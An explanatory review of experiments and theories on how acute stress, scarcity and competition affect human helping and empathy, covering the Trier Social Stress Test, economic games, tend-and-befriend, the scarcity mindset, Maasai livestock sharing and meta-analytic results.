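# Stress, scarcity and competition: do they make people help more or less?

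## The question and how helping and empathy are measured

Prosocial behaviour is action that benefits someone else, such as sharing, helping or cooperating, usually with some sacrifice by the person who acts. Psychologists and economists have run many experiments on how hardship changes it. People commonly expect hardship to draw people together, as when neighbours who have barely spoken share food after a flood, but also to set them against each other, as when shoppers strip the shelves before a storm.

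Experiments support both expectations, even when their designs look much alike. In *Social Value Orientation Moderated the Effect of Acute Stress*, participants who had completed a stressful task gave another person 37.5 tokens on average, compared with 29.4 from those who had not. Vinkers (2013) put 80 healthy men through either a stress test or a calm control condition, then let them donate money to a charity, and the stressed men gave less. Theory also supports both expectations. The review *Stress leads to prosocial action in immediate need situations* argues that stress increases helping, partly on the basis of the tend-and-befriend hypothesis (Shelley Taylor and colleagues' idea that stress leads people, women especially, to protect offspring and seek allies), but the older "fight or flight" account suggests that stress reduces it.

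The question also applies to machines. Some researchers propose building machines that need energy and can fail without it, hoping that a machine with its own needs would come to care about the needs of others. If need or competition makes people less caring, this design might also make machines less caring when they compete with humans for electricity or computing power.

### Stress, scarcity and competition

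Some of the confusion comes from running together three conditions that are easy to mistake for one another.

Acute stress is the short-lived bodily and mental response to a demand that seems to exceed one's resources. These resources include time, skill and composure as well as goods, which is probably one reason people confuse stress with scarcity. Material scarcity means having less money, food or other goods than one needs. In zero-sum competition, whatever one party gains, another loses.

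Stress, scarcity and competition can each occur without the others. Schwabe (2018) pooled 21 studies from one laboratory that used a three-minute procedure in which participants held a hand in ice water under social evaluation. Their felt stress, bodily arousal and cortisol (a stress hormone) all rose, but they lacked no goods and no rival gained from their discomfort. A family that cannot afford to heat its flat faces scarcity, but no neighbour gains from it, and after the third winter the family may spend most evenings without feeling stressed. Two well-fed friends who play cards for matchsticks are in zero-sum competition, but neither is short of anything or under stress.

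Real hardship often brings stress, scarcity and competition at once. When a drought leaves a village with one working well, people are thirsty and frightened, and every bucket one household draws leaves less water for the others. Researchers studying that village could not easily separate the effects of fear, thirst and rivalry. An experiment that uses ice water to cause stress is also weak evidence about droughts.

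### The stress response

The body responds to a stressor in two steps. The first takes seconds. According to *Learning and memory under stress*, the autonomic nervous system, which controls involuntary functions, releases noradrenaline and related chemicals that prepare the body to fight or flee. The system's sympathetic branch drives this step, increasing heart rate and blood flow. The excitation is brief because the opposing parasympathetic branch soon slows the body down.

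The second step is slower. The hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, prompts the pituitary gland to release a hormone into the bloodstream, and that hormone causes the outer layer of the adrenal glands to release cortisol. Labuschagne, Grace and colleagues, in *An introductory guide to conducting the Trier Social Stress Test*, put the peak of cortisol in blood at about ten minutes after the stressor begins. Researchers who measure cortisol in saliva wait longer for the peak, and *Estradiol Fluctuation, Sensitivity to Stress, and Depressive Symptoms in the Menopause Transition* gives 20 to 30 minutes.

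Stress may affect behaviour for longer than it raises cortisol, because cortisol also alters which genes brain cells express, and these effects take about an hour to appear. In *The Stress Response Is Adaptive in a Context- and State-Dependent Manner*, Krugers and Joëls (2025) distinguish two phases. Within roughly 15 minutes of the stressor, individuals are vigilant and fall back on simple habits that favour their own survival and that of those close to them. More than an hour afterwards, they reason more flexibly and, on this account, make more altruistic choices. Krugers and Joëls draw mostly on experiments with male animals, so the claim about altruism is best treated as a prediction to test in humans. It is still a reason to vary the delay between stressor and test, as Vinkers did by testing some of the men directly after the stressor and others 75 minutes later.

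### The Trier Social Stress Test

Most experimenters who want to cause acute stress use the Trier Social Stress Test, a mock job interview that dates from 1993. Frisch, Häusser and Mojzisch (2015), in *The Trier Social Stress Test as a paradigm*, describe the usual procedure. Participants imagine that they have applied for a dream job. They have three minutes to prepare, then five minutes to argue before two or three committee members in white coats that they are the best candidate. The committee members keep neutral faces and give no feedback while a video camera runs. Participants then spend five minutes on an awkward task they did not expect, such as counting down aloud from 2023 in steps of 17.

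The test causes stress by combining the threat of a bad judgement with a lack of control. Despite the story, there is no rival candidate. Participants need not be hungry either, since the protocol of Labuschagne and colleagues includes a glucose drink beforehand to even out differences in blood sugar. The test therefore comes close to isolating stress from competition and hunger, which is useful to an experimenter but also limits the result.

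A fair comparison needs a control group that does nearly the same things without the threat. In the placebo version, participants talk aloud about a film, a novel or a holiday and then do easy sums, with no committee or camera. In the "friendly" version, the committee members smile, and the experimenter tells participants they are in the control condition. In a group version, up to six people stand in a row, separated by dividing walls, and perform one after the other.

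Frisch and colleagues report that the standard test raises cortisol two- to threefold in about 70 to 80 per cent of participants. That is a strong effect for psychology, but it leaves 20 to 30 per cent of the "stressed" group with little hormonal response. If only three-quarters of a group respond, and only responders change how much they give, the average change across the group will be three-quarters of the change among responders. The share of responders is even lower inside a brain scanner, where experimenters use a different arithmetic task. *Acute stress reduces effortful prosocial behaviour* cites figures from 47.5 to 65 per cent.

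Cortisol levels are also only loosely related to how stressed people feel. The review *Coping with Stress in Athletes* cites a finding that only about a quarter of studies using the Trier test reported a significant correlation between the two. Researchers may therefore identify different participants as stressed depending on whether they measure cortisol or ask people how stressed they feel.

### Games with money

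After exposing participants to a stressor, researchers most often measure helping with an economic game, a laboratory task that measures sharing, trust, cooperation or punishment through choices about real money. Four games recur in these studies.

In the dictator game, one player receives €10, decides how much to give another player, and keeps the rest. The recipient has no say, so a purely selfish player gives nothing, and researchers count any gift as generosity. In some versions, the recipient is a charity.

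In the ultimatum game, unlike the dictator game, the responder can refuse the offer. The proposer again has €10 and offers, say, €3. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps €7 and the responder gets €3. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Researchers call refusal costly punishment, because the responder gives up €3 to deprive the proposer of €7. The offer is harder to interpret than a dictator's gift, since a proposer may offer half out of fairness or out of fear of a refusal.

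In the trust game, an investor with €10 sends, say, €4 to a trustee. The experimenter triples it, so the trustee holds €12 and may return as much of it as he likes. If he returns €6, the investor ends with €12 and the trustee with €6. If he returns nothing, the investor is left with €6. The amount sent serves as a measure of trust and the amount returned as a measure of trustworthiness.

The public goods game poses the same problem to a group. Suppose three players have €8 each and may pay into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies by 1.5 and divides equally among them. If all three pay in everything, the pot grows from €24 to €36 and each player gets €12. If one pays nothing while the other two pay in everything, the pot grows from €16 to €24 and each player gets €8 from it, so the one who paid nothing ends up with €16 and the others with €8. Each euro paid in returns only 50 cents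 to the payer, yet everyone is better off if all pay than if none do.

These games give precise measurements, and the choices have real costs. But only the dictator game comes close to measuring generosity alone, because in the others a player's choice also depends on how she expects the other players to act. A stressed investor who sends less may care less about the trustee, or may expect to be cheated. Even the dictator game is ambiguous, because stress may change how much people value money for themselves. A dictator who wants money more than before will give less even if her concern for the other person has not changed.

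### Effort on someone else's behalf

Giving away part of a windfall takes almost no effort, but much everyday help takes a lot. *Acute stress reduces effortful prosocial behaviour* describes a task in which helping takes physical effort. Participants lie in a scanner and, on each trial, choose between resting for one credit and squeezing a handgrip for two to ten credits. They must squeeze at 30 to 70 per cent of their maximum force for at least one second. On half the trials they earn the credits for themselves, and on the other half they earn them for the next participant, a stranger whom the experimenters call Thomas.

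The comparison between the two kinds of trial is the point of the design. If stress makes people unwilling to squeeze for anyone, that is fatigue or low motivation. If it makes them unwilling to squeeze for Thomas in particular, that is a change in prosocial motivation. The researchers put a number on it by fitting a curve to each participant's choices, in which the value of an offer falls with the square of the effort:

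value = reward − K × effort²

K measures how much effort reduces the value of a reward, and each participant has one K for working for himself and another for working for Thomas. In an invented example, a participant is offered eight credits for effort level 4. With a K of 0.2, the offer is worth 8 − 0.2 × 16 = 4.8 credits, more than the one credit for resting, so he will probably work. With a K of 0.5, it is worth nothing, and he will probably rest. A participant with a K of 0.2 for himself and 0.5 for Thomas would work for his own gain but leave Thomas with one credit.

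The task also has limitations. The benefit is still money and the beneficiary is a name on a screen, so the choices may not predict well how someone treats a friend or responds to an injury. Results at high effort levels are also hard to interpret, because people may be reluctant to squeeze for either recipient, which can hide any difference between the two.

### Empathy, and why it is not the same as help

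Affective empathy is feeling something of what another person feels, for example distress at their pain. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person feels or thinks, without necessarily sharing it. Heyers, Schrödter and colleagues (2025), in *(State) empathy*, also distinguish trait empathy, a person's general capacity for empathy, from state empathy, its expression in a particular situation. Questionnaire ratings of how readily people get caught up in the feelings of characters in a novel mainly measure the trait. A stress experiment needs a measure of the state, because a quarter of an hour of discomfort is not expected to change the trait.

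One common method is to show participants pictures or films of someone in pain, such as a needle entering a hand, and ask how much it hurts the other person and how unpleasant it is to watch. The first rating mainly reflects cognitive empathy and the second mainly affective empathy, but other things can influence both. For example, a viewer may find the scene unpleasant because she dislikes needles. Other tests show photographs of people experiencing various emotions and ask participants to identify each emotion and rate how far they share it. Heyers and colleagues suspect that such differences between tests explain part of the disagreement among stress studies, and they warn against generalising from empathy for pain to empathy for other emotions.

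Brain scans don't depend on people's own reports, which may reflect what sounds kind, but they are hard to interpret. Heyers and colleagues include the left anterior insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, in a network for state empathy. But the anterior insula also responds when people weigh rewards against effort, and stress affects it, which is why the handgrip researchers studied it. More activity there while people watch a film of someone in pain is consistent with more empathy but doesn't prove it.

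Empathy and helping need separate measures because either can occur without the other. Someone overwhelmed by a stranger's distress may find relief by looking away or leaving rather than helping, and a swindler may read his victim's feelings very accurately. People also donate out of duty, habit or concern for their reputation while feeling very little empathy. Heyers and colleagues cite a proposal that compassion, which includes a motivation to act, links empathy to helping, and that empathy without compassion does not automatically lead to prosocial behaviour. So stress could increase people's distress at others' pain while leaving their giving unchanged or even reducing it, and studies that found these effects would not contradict each other.

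### Comparing results across studies

Researchers measure helping in different units, such as tokens, euros and squeezes of a handgrip, so they compare results using the standardised mean difference. This is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary around their group's average. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

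In the token experiment at the start of this section, for example, the stressed group gave about 8 tokens more than the control group. The standard deviation within the groups was just under 18, so the standardised difference is about 0.45. If giving follows a bell curve, the average stressed participant gave more than about two-thirds of the control participants did. This is a moderate effect, though it was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047).

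*Does stress make us more—or less—prosocial?* (Nitschke, Forbes and Lamm, 2022) combined 23 studies of acute stress and economic games, with 2,197 participants, and found a standardised difference of −0.06 for prosocial behaviour. In the token game, that would be a gap of about one token. An average so close to zero could mean that stress hardly affects anyone's giving, or that effects in opposite directions cancel out. If half the participants gave 8 tokens more under stress and the other half gave 8 fewer, the standardised difference would be zero, and only a wider spread of gifts in the stressed group would suggest that stress had an effect.

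## Why hardship might make people help more, or less

Stress may make some people help more and others help less. There are several theories about who changes in which direction, and under what conditions. They differ mainly on whom people help, what people are short of, and whether the giver gains or loses when another person does well.

### Tend-and-befriend

The older account of how animals respond to threat is fight-or-flight, which Walter Cannon described in 1932 and which guided stress research for decades. A threatened animal attacks if it has a realistic chance of winning and runs if it doesn't. Researchers who extend the idea to people count social withdrawal and drinking as kinds of flight, but helping has no obvious place in the account.

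Taylor, Klein and colleagues (2000), in *Biobehavioral Responses to Stress in Females*, objected that the evidence for fight or flight came mostly from males, especially male rats. Before 1995, women made up about 17 per cent of participants in laboratory studies of the body's response to stress. Even in the 200 studies that Taylor and colleagues collected from 1985 onwards, 66 per cent of the 14,548 participants were male. Researchers had often left females out because hormonal cycles made their results hard to interpret. Taylor and colleagues suspected that the results also looked confusing because females under threat were mostly doing something other than fighting or fleeing.

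Their alternative starts from the care of young. A mother who attacks a predator may leave her infant unprotected, and one who flees with a toddler runs slowly. Females who hid and quietened their young ("tending") and kept up ties with others who would help them ("befriending") would therefore have left more surviving offspring. Both sexes have the same basic hormonal response to a threat, but on this account they tend to act on it differently.

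The proposed mechanism centres on oxytocin, a hormone that also acts in childbirth and nursing. Both sexes release it under many kinds of stress. Rats given extra oxytocin become calmer and spend more time in contact with other rats. Oestrogen strengthens the hormone's effects, while androgens such as testosterone inhibit its release under stress, so the same stress could push females towards company more strongly than it pushes males. Taylor (2011), in *Tend and Befriend Theory*, later compared the need for company to hunger. When a person has too little contact, oxytocin and the brain's own opioids prompt them to look for more. Friendly contact then lowers the stress response, while hostile contact raises it.

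Much of the behavioural evidence concerns how people cope with strain. Of 26 studies that compared the sexes, 25 found that women sought or used social support more than men, and one found no difference. Taylor later described the difference as relatively modest. In research on working parents, children reported more love from their mothers on the days when the mothers' work had been most stressful, whereas fathers tended to withdraw or quarrel. Chronically stressed mothers were somewhat more likely to withdraw on their worst days, so stress may make mothers more affectionate only up to a point.

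Most of this evidence is about seeking company, which is different from helping. A frightened person who phones a friend is receiving help. The theory needs a further step to explain generosity. Alliances last only if people give as well as take, so someone who wants allies has a reason to be good to them. That reason applies to children, friends and potential friends, but hardly to an anonymous stranger who will never learn who gave the money. The women in the studies that Taylor and colleagues reviewed were also selective, choosing to wait for a stressful experience alone rather than with a man they did not know.

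Taylor and colleagues also expected befriending to be especially common when resources are scarce, and they pointed to networks in which poor women share money, goods and childcare. But in some of their primate examples, groups of related females cooperate partly to drive others away from the best feeding sites. Befriending may therefore increase help for allies while reducing it for everyone else.

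One objection is that almost any behaviour can be given an evolutionary story. Taylor acknowledged this, and her group tried to guard against it by keeping only claims with both biological and behavioural support. The safeguard is weaker than it sounds, because much of the biological support comes from rodents and the behavioural support from humans and other primates. A rival explanation is that girls who grow up expecting to care for others may keep doing so under stress, with no special hormones involved. Taylor and colleagues replied that social roles can't explain similar behaviour in other species. But other species vary a good deal. In titi monkeys, fathers rear the young and mothers avoid being left alone with them. This species would be a good test, because if investment in offspring drives tending, the fathers should be the ones who tend under threat.

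The claims about oxytocin are also hard to test. Women whose relationships were going badly had high levels of it, but in another study higher levels went with smaller cortisol responses to stress. Taylor explains this by proposing that oxytocin rises as a signal to seek company and helps to calm the person once she finds it. This is coherent, but it means that neither a high nor a low level in a stressed woman clearly contradicts the theory. In 2000, Taylor and colleagues called the role of oxytocin a credible hypothesis that was "not definitively established".

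The predicted sex difference has also changed. In *Sex differences in biobehavioral responses to threat*, Taylor, Gruenewald and colleagues (2002) called it "premature and potentially flawed" to extend the model to men. By 2011, Taylor was writing that both sexes turn to others under stress, and suggested that vasopressin, a closely related hormone, might do for men some of what oxytocin does for women. In *An Attachment Theoretical Perspective on Tend-and-Befriend Stress Reactions*, Levy, Hlay and colleagues (2019) gave questionnaires to 237 young adults and argued that a person's attachment style (how anxious or avoidant they are in close relationships) predicts tending and befriending better than sex does.

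These parts of the theory could fail separately. If stressed men and women became equally sociable, the claim about sex differences would be wrong, but the rest could still be right. If women's responses did not vary over the menstrual cycle or weaken after menopause, the proposed role of oestrogen would be doubtful. The whole theory would fail if stressed people were no more likely than calm ones to protect their children or to seek and support allies. Experimenters have mostly tested it with money games between strangers, where its prediction is weakest.

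### Self-focus and changed reward sensitivity

Stress might also make people less generous, and *Acute stress reduces effortful prosocial behaviour* gives two possible reasons. One is that people struggling with a demand focus on their own condition, so they give less weight to other people's needs in their decisions. This fits the idea that vigilance and self-protective habits dominate in the first 15 minutes after a stressor, which suggests that any drop in helping should be largest then.

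The other possible reason is a change in reward sensitivity, meaning how strongly a person responds to the prospect of a gain. Stress could make people want money more, and so keep more of it, or want it less, and so perhaps give more away. Researchers need to establish which of these happens before they can use reward sensitivity to predict how stress affects giving.

Stress may also reduce helping by making people less willing to exert effort. Stressed rats become less willing to work for a reward, although they prefer the same rewards as before, and stressed people avoid demanding mental and physical tasks. A stressed person who refuses to help a colleague move a desk may therefore care about the colleague as much as ever.

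The handgrip task can separate this reluctance from self-focus. If stressed participants reduced their effort equally for themselves and for Thomas, the stranger, that would be evidence against self-focus. Larger gifts to strangers directly after a stressor would also be evidence against it.

Self-focus and tend-and-befriend conflict only over some recipients. A stressed woman could become more attentive to her sister and less attentive to Thomas. To test that, an experimenter would need to let the same participants help both kinds of recipient, with the same sums at stake.

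### The scarcity mindset

A person can feel short of something without feeling alarmed. *Why scarcity can both increase and decrease prosocial behaviour* (Civai, Elbaek and Capraro, 2024) defines scarcity as the feeling of not having enough of what one needs, which could be time or companionship as well as money. This is broader than material scarcity, since a well-paid surgeon may feel short of time.

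The "scarcity mindset" is the narrowed attention and mental load said to follow from that feeling. Psychologists call the narrowing "tunnelling", meaning that people focus on what they lack and neglect everything else. A shopper short of money, for example, may study the price of each item but overlook information about a discount. The load comes from worry, which takes up working memory. People under load deliberate less and rely more on mental shortcuts, their emotions, and what they expect others to do.

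Neither process is inherently selfish. Someone preoccupied with food may overlook a neighbour's loneliness but notice at once that he isn't eating. Depending on experience, a person's shortcut may be to share with those who have shared before or to look after their own. Civai and colleagues therefore predict no single effect of scarcity on helping. In their framework, one important condition is whether helping can restore what is missing. Scarcity should increase helping if it can, but increase selfishness if a selfish act would restore what is missing more easily.

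Civai and colleagues' main example comes from the COVID-19 lockdowns. People who mostly missed social contact were more likely to cooperate in a public goods game and to give up time outside so that the lockdown would end sooner for everyone. People who mostly missed their freedom were less likely to do either. Civai and colleagues explain that cooperating helped people regain company but not freedom. This is not very convincing, because ending a lockdown sooner also restores freedom. One could have used the same framework to predict that people who missed their freedom would cooperate more. Sociable people may also miss company more and be more cooperative anyway.

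The framework also includes many other conditions. Some are lasting, such as a person's general capacity for empathy or the strictness of local norms, and these change how strongly scarcity affects behaviour. Others are temporary, such as guilt, compassion or an expectation about what others will do, and scarcity affects behaviour through them. Civai and colleagues use these conditions to explain parochialism, the tendency to favour members of one's own group over outsiders. They argue that scarcity can make people more generous, even to outsiders, in a village where everyone faces the same lean season and expects favours to be returned, but that it leads people to guard what they have when they are less sure what to expect of one another.

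The framework has so many conditions that researchers can easily explain a result afterwards. A fair test would specify in advance when helping restores the missing resource, and vary this while keeping people equally short of it. For example, hungry participants could be asked to share tokens, where sharing either would or would not bring them food later. If they shared the same amount in both cases, the framework's central claim would be wrong. Its starting point is also open to doubt, because researchers who repeated early scarcity experiments have had mixed results.

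### Risk pooling among Maasai herders

The scarcity framework does not explain how giving away a scarce resource could restore it. One practical answer comes from the Maasai, cattle herders of East Africa. Two herders may form a relationship called *osotua*, their word for umbilical cord. A herder asks his partner for animals only when he is in need, and only for as many as he needs. The partner gives them if he can do so without endangering his own survival. The gift creates no debt, and it is improper even to speak of repayment. Maasai also make ordinary loans of livestock, called *esile*, which the borrower must repay with an animal at least as valuable. If he dies first, his heirs inherit the debt.

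*Cooperation in an Uncertain World* (Aktipis, de Aguiar and colleagues, 2016) compared the two systems in a computer simulation. Each run had two households with 70 animals each. A household needed at least 64 to support itself, so losing seven animals put it in need. The herds grew by an average of 3.4 per cent a year, and drought or disease struck at random.

Under the osotua rule, a household below 64 asks for enough animals to get back to 64, and its partner gives as many of those as it can without falling below 64 itself. In an invented case, a household with 58 animals asks for six. A partner with 90 gives all six, but a partner with 67 gives only three. Under the debt rule, the partner also refuses if an earlier debt is unpaid, and never lends more than a set amount.

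Herds survived longest when both households gave according to need, less long under the debt rule, and least long when the households exchanged nothing. Need-based giving also left wealth more equally spread, and its survival advantage was clearest when a disaster took 20 to 30 per cent of a herd. Herds probably survived longer under need-based giving because a lender who refuses a household over an unpaid debt may lose the partner he would have turned to later.

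Neither system reliably did better than no exchange unless herders granted at least 80 per cent of the requests they were supposed to. The simulated herders followed the rules because the researchers programmed them to, so the simulation shows that giving can benefit herders but is little evidence of whether hardship makes real people give. Real herders could cheat by asking when they have plenty or by hiding what they own. Cattle are hard to hide, though. Among 183 Mukogodo Maasai men, the number of animals in a man's herd was almost perfectly correlated with the number he owned (0.98). Bank savings are easier to hide, so need-based giving may be harder to sustain where people keep their wealth in banks.

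Risk pooling works because misfortunes fall on different people at different times. *Node Survival in Networks under Correlated Attacks* describes the first version of the simulation, in which disasters struck randomly chosen herders at random times. In a regional drought, however, every herder needs help that no one can give. Aktipis and colleagues expect that neither gifts nor loans beyond close kin would be worthwhile when all needs arise at once. They also expect loans to work well when needs are staggered but predictable, because each side then knows when its turn will come.

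This can be consistent with the claim that poverty strengthens networks of mutual help, because even neighbours who are poor all year rarely have emergencies at the same time. One woman may lose her job in March and another may fall ill in June. A shock that reaches everyone in the same week would be a better test of whether risk pooling explains the help. If people helped their neighbours as much then as after a loss to a single household, something other than risk pooling would have to explain it.

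### Stake

In the herding simulation, exchange made each household's survival depend on the other's luck. The two households' survival times were unrelated when they exchanged nothing, but the correlation was 0.40 under the debt rule and 0.54 under need-based giving.

A stake measures this kind of dependence. It is how much one party gains or loses when another's welfare changes. Call the stake *s*, the benefit of a gift to the recipient *b*, and its cost to the giver *c*, with benefit and cost both measured in welfare. Helping pays the giver when

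s × b > c

If a giver has a stake of 0.5 in the recipient, a gift that loses the giver 2 is worth making only if the recipient gains more than 4. When the stake is zero, any gift that loses the giver something is a net loss. Two applicants for one job have a negative stake in each other, so a candidate who helps the other loses whatever the help requires and also strengthens a rival. Hamilton's rule, which biologists use to explain help between relatives, has the same form, with genetic relatedness in place of the stake.

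Shortage can tip this inequality either way, because a gift hurts the giver more when the giver is short and helps the recipient more when the recipient is short. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a giver is considering a gift of 5 units, and a person's welfare is the natural logarithm of what she holds, an assumption economists call logarithmic utility. Losing 5 units then hurts someone with 25 much more than someone with 100.

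At first the giver holds 100 and the recipient 20. A gift of 5 lowers the giver's utility by ln(100/95), about 0.051, and raises the recipient's by ln(25/20), about 0.223. The giver breaks even at a stake of about 0.23, which is the loss divided by the gain.

Now suppose the giver loses three-quarters of her holdings and the recipient loses nothing, so she holds 25 and the recipient holds 20. The gift would swap their positions, so she would lose as much welfare as the recipient gained. The break-even stake rises to 1, which means the giver would have to gain as much from the recipient's welfare as from her own.

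If the shortage takes three-quarters of what each has, the giver is left with 25 and the recipient with 5. The giver still loses 0.223 by giving, but the recipient's holdings double, a gain of ln(10/5), or about 0.693. The break-even stake is therefore about 0.32. A giver whose concern for the recipient stays the same, at a stake of 0.5, would help before the shortage and after one that hit both of them, but not after one that hit only her.

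The example depends heavily on the logarithm. If the giver needs 22 units to keep her own household alive, giving away 5 of her 25 leaves her short and harms her far more than the logarithm implies. The herding simulation has a survival threshold of this kind, which is why it allows so little giving when everyone is short. In a real shortage, the prediction that applies depends on how close potential givers are to such a threshold. A shortage can also change the stake. A drought may make a farmer more dependent on a neighbour's labour, or leave the neighbour too poor ever to return a favour.

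This theory would be weaker if people helped rivals as readily as partners when helping took the same sacrifice and brought the same benefit. It already doesn't easily explain why people give to anonymous strangers in the dictator game, since the giver has no stake in the stranger's welfare. One reply is that people in the laboratory follow habits from daily life, where they often meet strangers again. That may well be true, but it makes the theory harder to refute.

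### The scale of competition

How much competition reduces helping depends on who is competing with whom. Two farmers who share a well compete for its water in a dry year. If they also sell grain in a distant city, they compete there with thousands of others, so one farmer's good harvest barely hurts the other.

A second example is a three-player public goods game in which each unit contributed returns 0.5 to every member of the group. If one player contributes 1 unit and the others contribute nothing, she gets back 0.5 and ends up 0.5 worse off, while each groupmate ends up 0.5 better off. She has therefore fallen 1 behind each groupmate, but only 0.5 behind players in other groups, whose holdings haven't changed.

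Contributing sets a player back more when the prize goes to the richest member of each group than when it goes to the richest player across all groups. In the first case, all her rivals are groupmates, and contributing puts her one unit behind each of them. In the second, most of her rivals are outsiders, and she loses only half a unit relative to them.

The contrast is sharper when all three contribute. Each pays 1, receives 1.5, and ends up 0.5 better off. This doesn't help them in a contest within the group, because they are still level with one another, but in an open contest it puts each of them 0.5 ahead of every player whose group contributed nothing. Players are still tempted to hold back, though, because one who lets her groupmates do the contributing finishes ahead of everyone.

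A prize for the group with the highest total would make groupmates allies, since each unit contributed adds 0.5 to that total, and would make members of other groups rivals. Competition between groups could therefore make people more generous within their group and less generous toward other groups, much as among the primates that band together to hold a feeding site. Experimenters have compared a prize within the group with an open prize. If people gave equally under both, the theory would be wrong about what drives them.

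### Predictions for four situations

The table gives each theory's prediction for helping. In a shared shortage, everyone lacks the same thing at once. In a one-sided shortage, only the giver or only the recipient lacks it.

| Theory | Acute stress | Shared shortage | One-sided shortage | Rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tend-and-befriend | More help for children and allies, especially from women; unclear for strangers | More help within networks of kin and friends | Whoever is short turns to allies; unclear for strangers | More help for allies, probably less for outsiders |
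| Self-focus | Less help, especially for strangers and soon after the stressor | Less, if the shortage is stressful | Less, if the giver is the one under stress | Less, if the rivalry is stressful |
| Changed reward sensitivity | Less if stress makes people want money more, more if it makes them want it less | No separate prediction | No separate prediction | No separate prediction |
| Scarcity mindset (2024 framework) | No direct prediction | More if helping restores what is missing, less if selfishness restores it | The same, if the giver is the one who feels short | Less, if taking from the rival restores what is missing |
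| Risk pooling | No prediction | Little help beyond close kin | More if the recipient is short and the giver can spare it; none from a giver below the survival threshold | No prediction |
| Stake and scale of competition | No prediction unless stress changes costs, benefits or stakes | Little change, unless givers are near a survival threshold | More if the recipient is short, less if the giver is | Less, especially when the rivals belong to the same group |

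## Stress experiments with money games

The experiment that researchers most often cite in favour of tend-and-befriend measured how men treated strangers. In *The Social Dimension of Stress Reactivity*, von Dawans and Heinrichs (2012) recruited 72 male students in Zurich, tested them in groups of six, and analysed the choices of 67. Of these, 34 took a group version of the Trier test, with 12 minutes of public speaking and later 8 minutes of mental arithmetic. The other 33 read aloud together in low voices and did some easy counting. Each man made 12 choices after the first task and 12 more after the second, so the stressed men made their choices midway through the stress test or just after it.

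Their partners were 72 other people who had been through neither procedure, so a bond from suffering together could not explain any generosity. Every choice had two options. In the sharing game, for example, a man could keep 30 units for himself or split them equally with his partner. In the trust game, he could settle for 14 units each or let his partner choose whether to split 60 units equally or keep them all. He also played the partner's part, which measured his trustworthiness. In the punishment game, a form of the ultimatum game, he could refuse an unfair offer, such as 2 units out of 50. In the last game, which involved no partner, he chose between a safe gamble that paid 27 or 23 units and a risky one that paid 52 or 4.

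The stressed men trusted more, were more trustworthy and shared more, with standardised differences of 0.62, 0.60 and 0.57. Stress hardly changed how much they punished or gambled (−0.10 and −0.07). Trusting a stranger is itself a gamble, so if stress had just made the men reckless, they would probably have taken more risks with the dice as well. They also did about as well as the control group on an attention test, so mental overload is an unlikely explanation.

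However, the men gave up little money by being generous. Sharing 15 units cost a man less than 40 Swiss centimes, in a session that paid him at least 80 francs. The hormonal evidence is also weak, because cortisol did not predict the men's choices. Neither did felt stress, though men whose hearts beat faster during the stressful tasks tended to be more prosocial.

Men are a demanding test of tend-and-befriend because the original hypothesis was that they would fight or flee. The Zurich result therefore counted against the claimed sex difference and supported the broader idea that people under threat look for allies. No women took part, so the study could not show whether they respond more strongly.

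### The same games with women

Seven years later, von Dawans, Ditzen and colleagues repeated the experiment in Germany with 94 women, 44 of them in the stress condition (*Effects of acute stress on social behavior in women*). Their partners in the games were also women. Stress increased trustworthiness (0.41) and sharing (0.51), and again had almost no effect on punishment or gambling. The stressed women also reported a stronger wish to have someone close to them in the room, which is the theory's most direct prediction.

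Trust rose by only 0.20, which was not statistically significant. Von Dawans and her colleagues suggest that trusting is riskier than sharing, because a woman who shares knows exactly what she will keep, and they cite evidence that women take fewer financial risks than men. But the two experiments took place in different countries with slightly different payoffs, and the researchers warn against comparing the sizes of the effects. Chance could also easily produce a gap like the one between 0.62 and 0.20 in samples this small.

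The team tested women who were either in the second half of the menstrual cycle or taking the contraceptive pill. Pill use did not significantly change the effect of stress on trust, trustworthiness or sharing. This is only weak evidence against the proposed role of oestrogen, because the women had chosen for themselves whether to take the pill and the team did not measure oestrogen.

### Less giving and less trust

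Vinkers, Zorn and colleagues found the opposite in *Time-dependent changes in altruistic punishment following stress* (2013). They used the group procedure, and stressed men gave less of their €10 to Unicef whether they decided directly afterwards or 75 minutes later. The self-focus explanation predicts a larger drop soon after stress, and Krugers and Joëls expect more altruism later, but neither pattern appeared. With about 20 men in each of the four groups, however, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference between the two times.

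Steinbeis and colleagues (2015), in *The effects of stress and affiliation on social decision-making*, suspected that stressing men in groups had created the befriending effect. Men who face a panel alongside five others may feel some solidarity, which could carry over to the games even when their partners are outsiders. The team therefore stressed men one at a time. Among the 145 participants, the stressed men trusted less than the control group did.

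The group procedure can't be the whole explanation, because Vinkers also used it and found less giving. *Associations between burnout symptoms and social behaviour* offers an even closer comparison. It put 70 people through the group stress test or its control condition, then had them make similar choices about trust, trustworthiness, sharing and risk. Stress reduced trust, with a standardised difference of roughly 0.6, but did not significantly change the other measures. Two experiments with much the same method therefore found effects on trust that were similar in size but opposite in direction.

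In *To trust, or not to trust?*, participants faced a stressor with or without social evaluation and played a trust game after a short or long delay. Stress was again associated with less trust overall, but participants who reacted more strongly to it trusted more. Heart rate and trust were similarly linked in Zurich. People who care a lot about others may both react more strongly to a hostile panel and be more trusting anyway. If so, a correlation between bodily reaction and trust among stressed people would not show that stress increases trust.

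Sollberger and colleagues found in 2016 that stress made people more likely to donate, but that they gave smaller amounts at higher levels of stress. Researchers have since cited the experiment as evidence both that stress increases prosocial behaviour and that it reduces it.

### The average across 23 studies

Nitschke and colleagues' near-zero average for prosocial behaviour (−0.06) is based on 77 effects. Their average for costly punishment was −0.11, and neither differed reliably from zero. The type of stressor, the participants' sex and the delay before the game made no detectable difference, but the complexity of the decision and whether the money went to a person or a charity made some. In *Tend-and-befriend toward peers, fight-or-flight toward stressors* (2026), Oswald, Dvorak and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Chrusciel and colleagues for the same general conclusion, that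 stress does not consistently increase or decrease prosocial behaviour.

Individual experiments probably disagree partly because they are small. The 2,197 participants average about 96 per study, or 48 in each of two groups. A study of that size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a standardised difference of about 0.57. For the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.2, it would need nearly 400 people in each group. Most of these experiments were therefore too small to detect a small effect reliably, and a null result from one of them is weak evidence that there is no effect.

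Small experiments also exaggerate the effects they find. In a sample the size of the Zurich one, a difference has to reach about 0.49 to be significant. If the true effect of stress on sharing were 0.2, any significant increase in such a sample would be more than twice the true size. The real effects, in either direction, are probably smaller than the striking ones reported in this literature.

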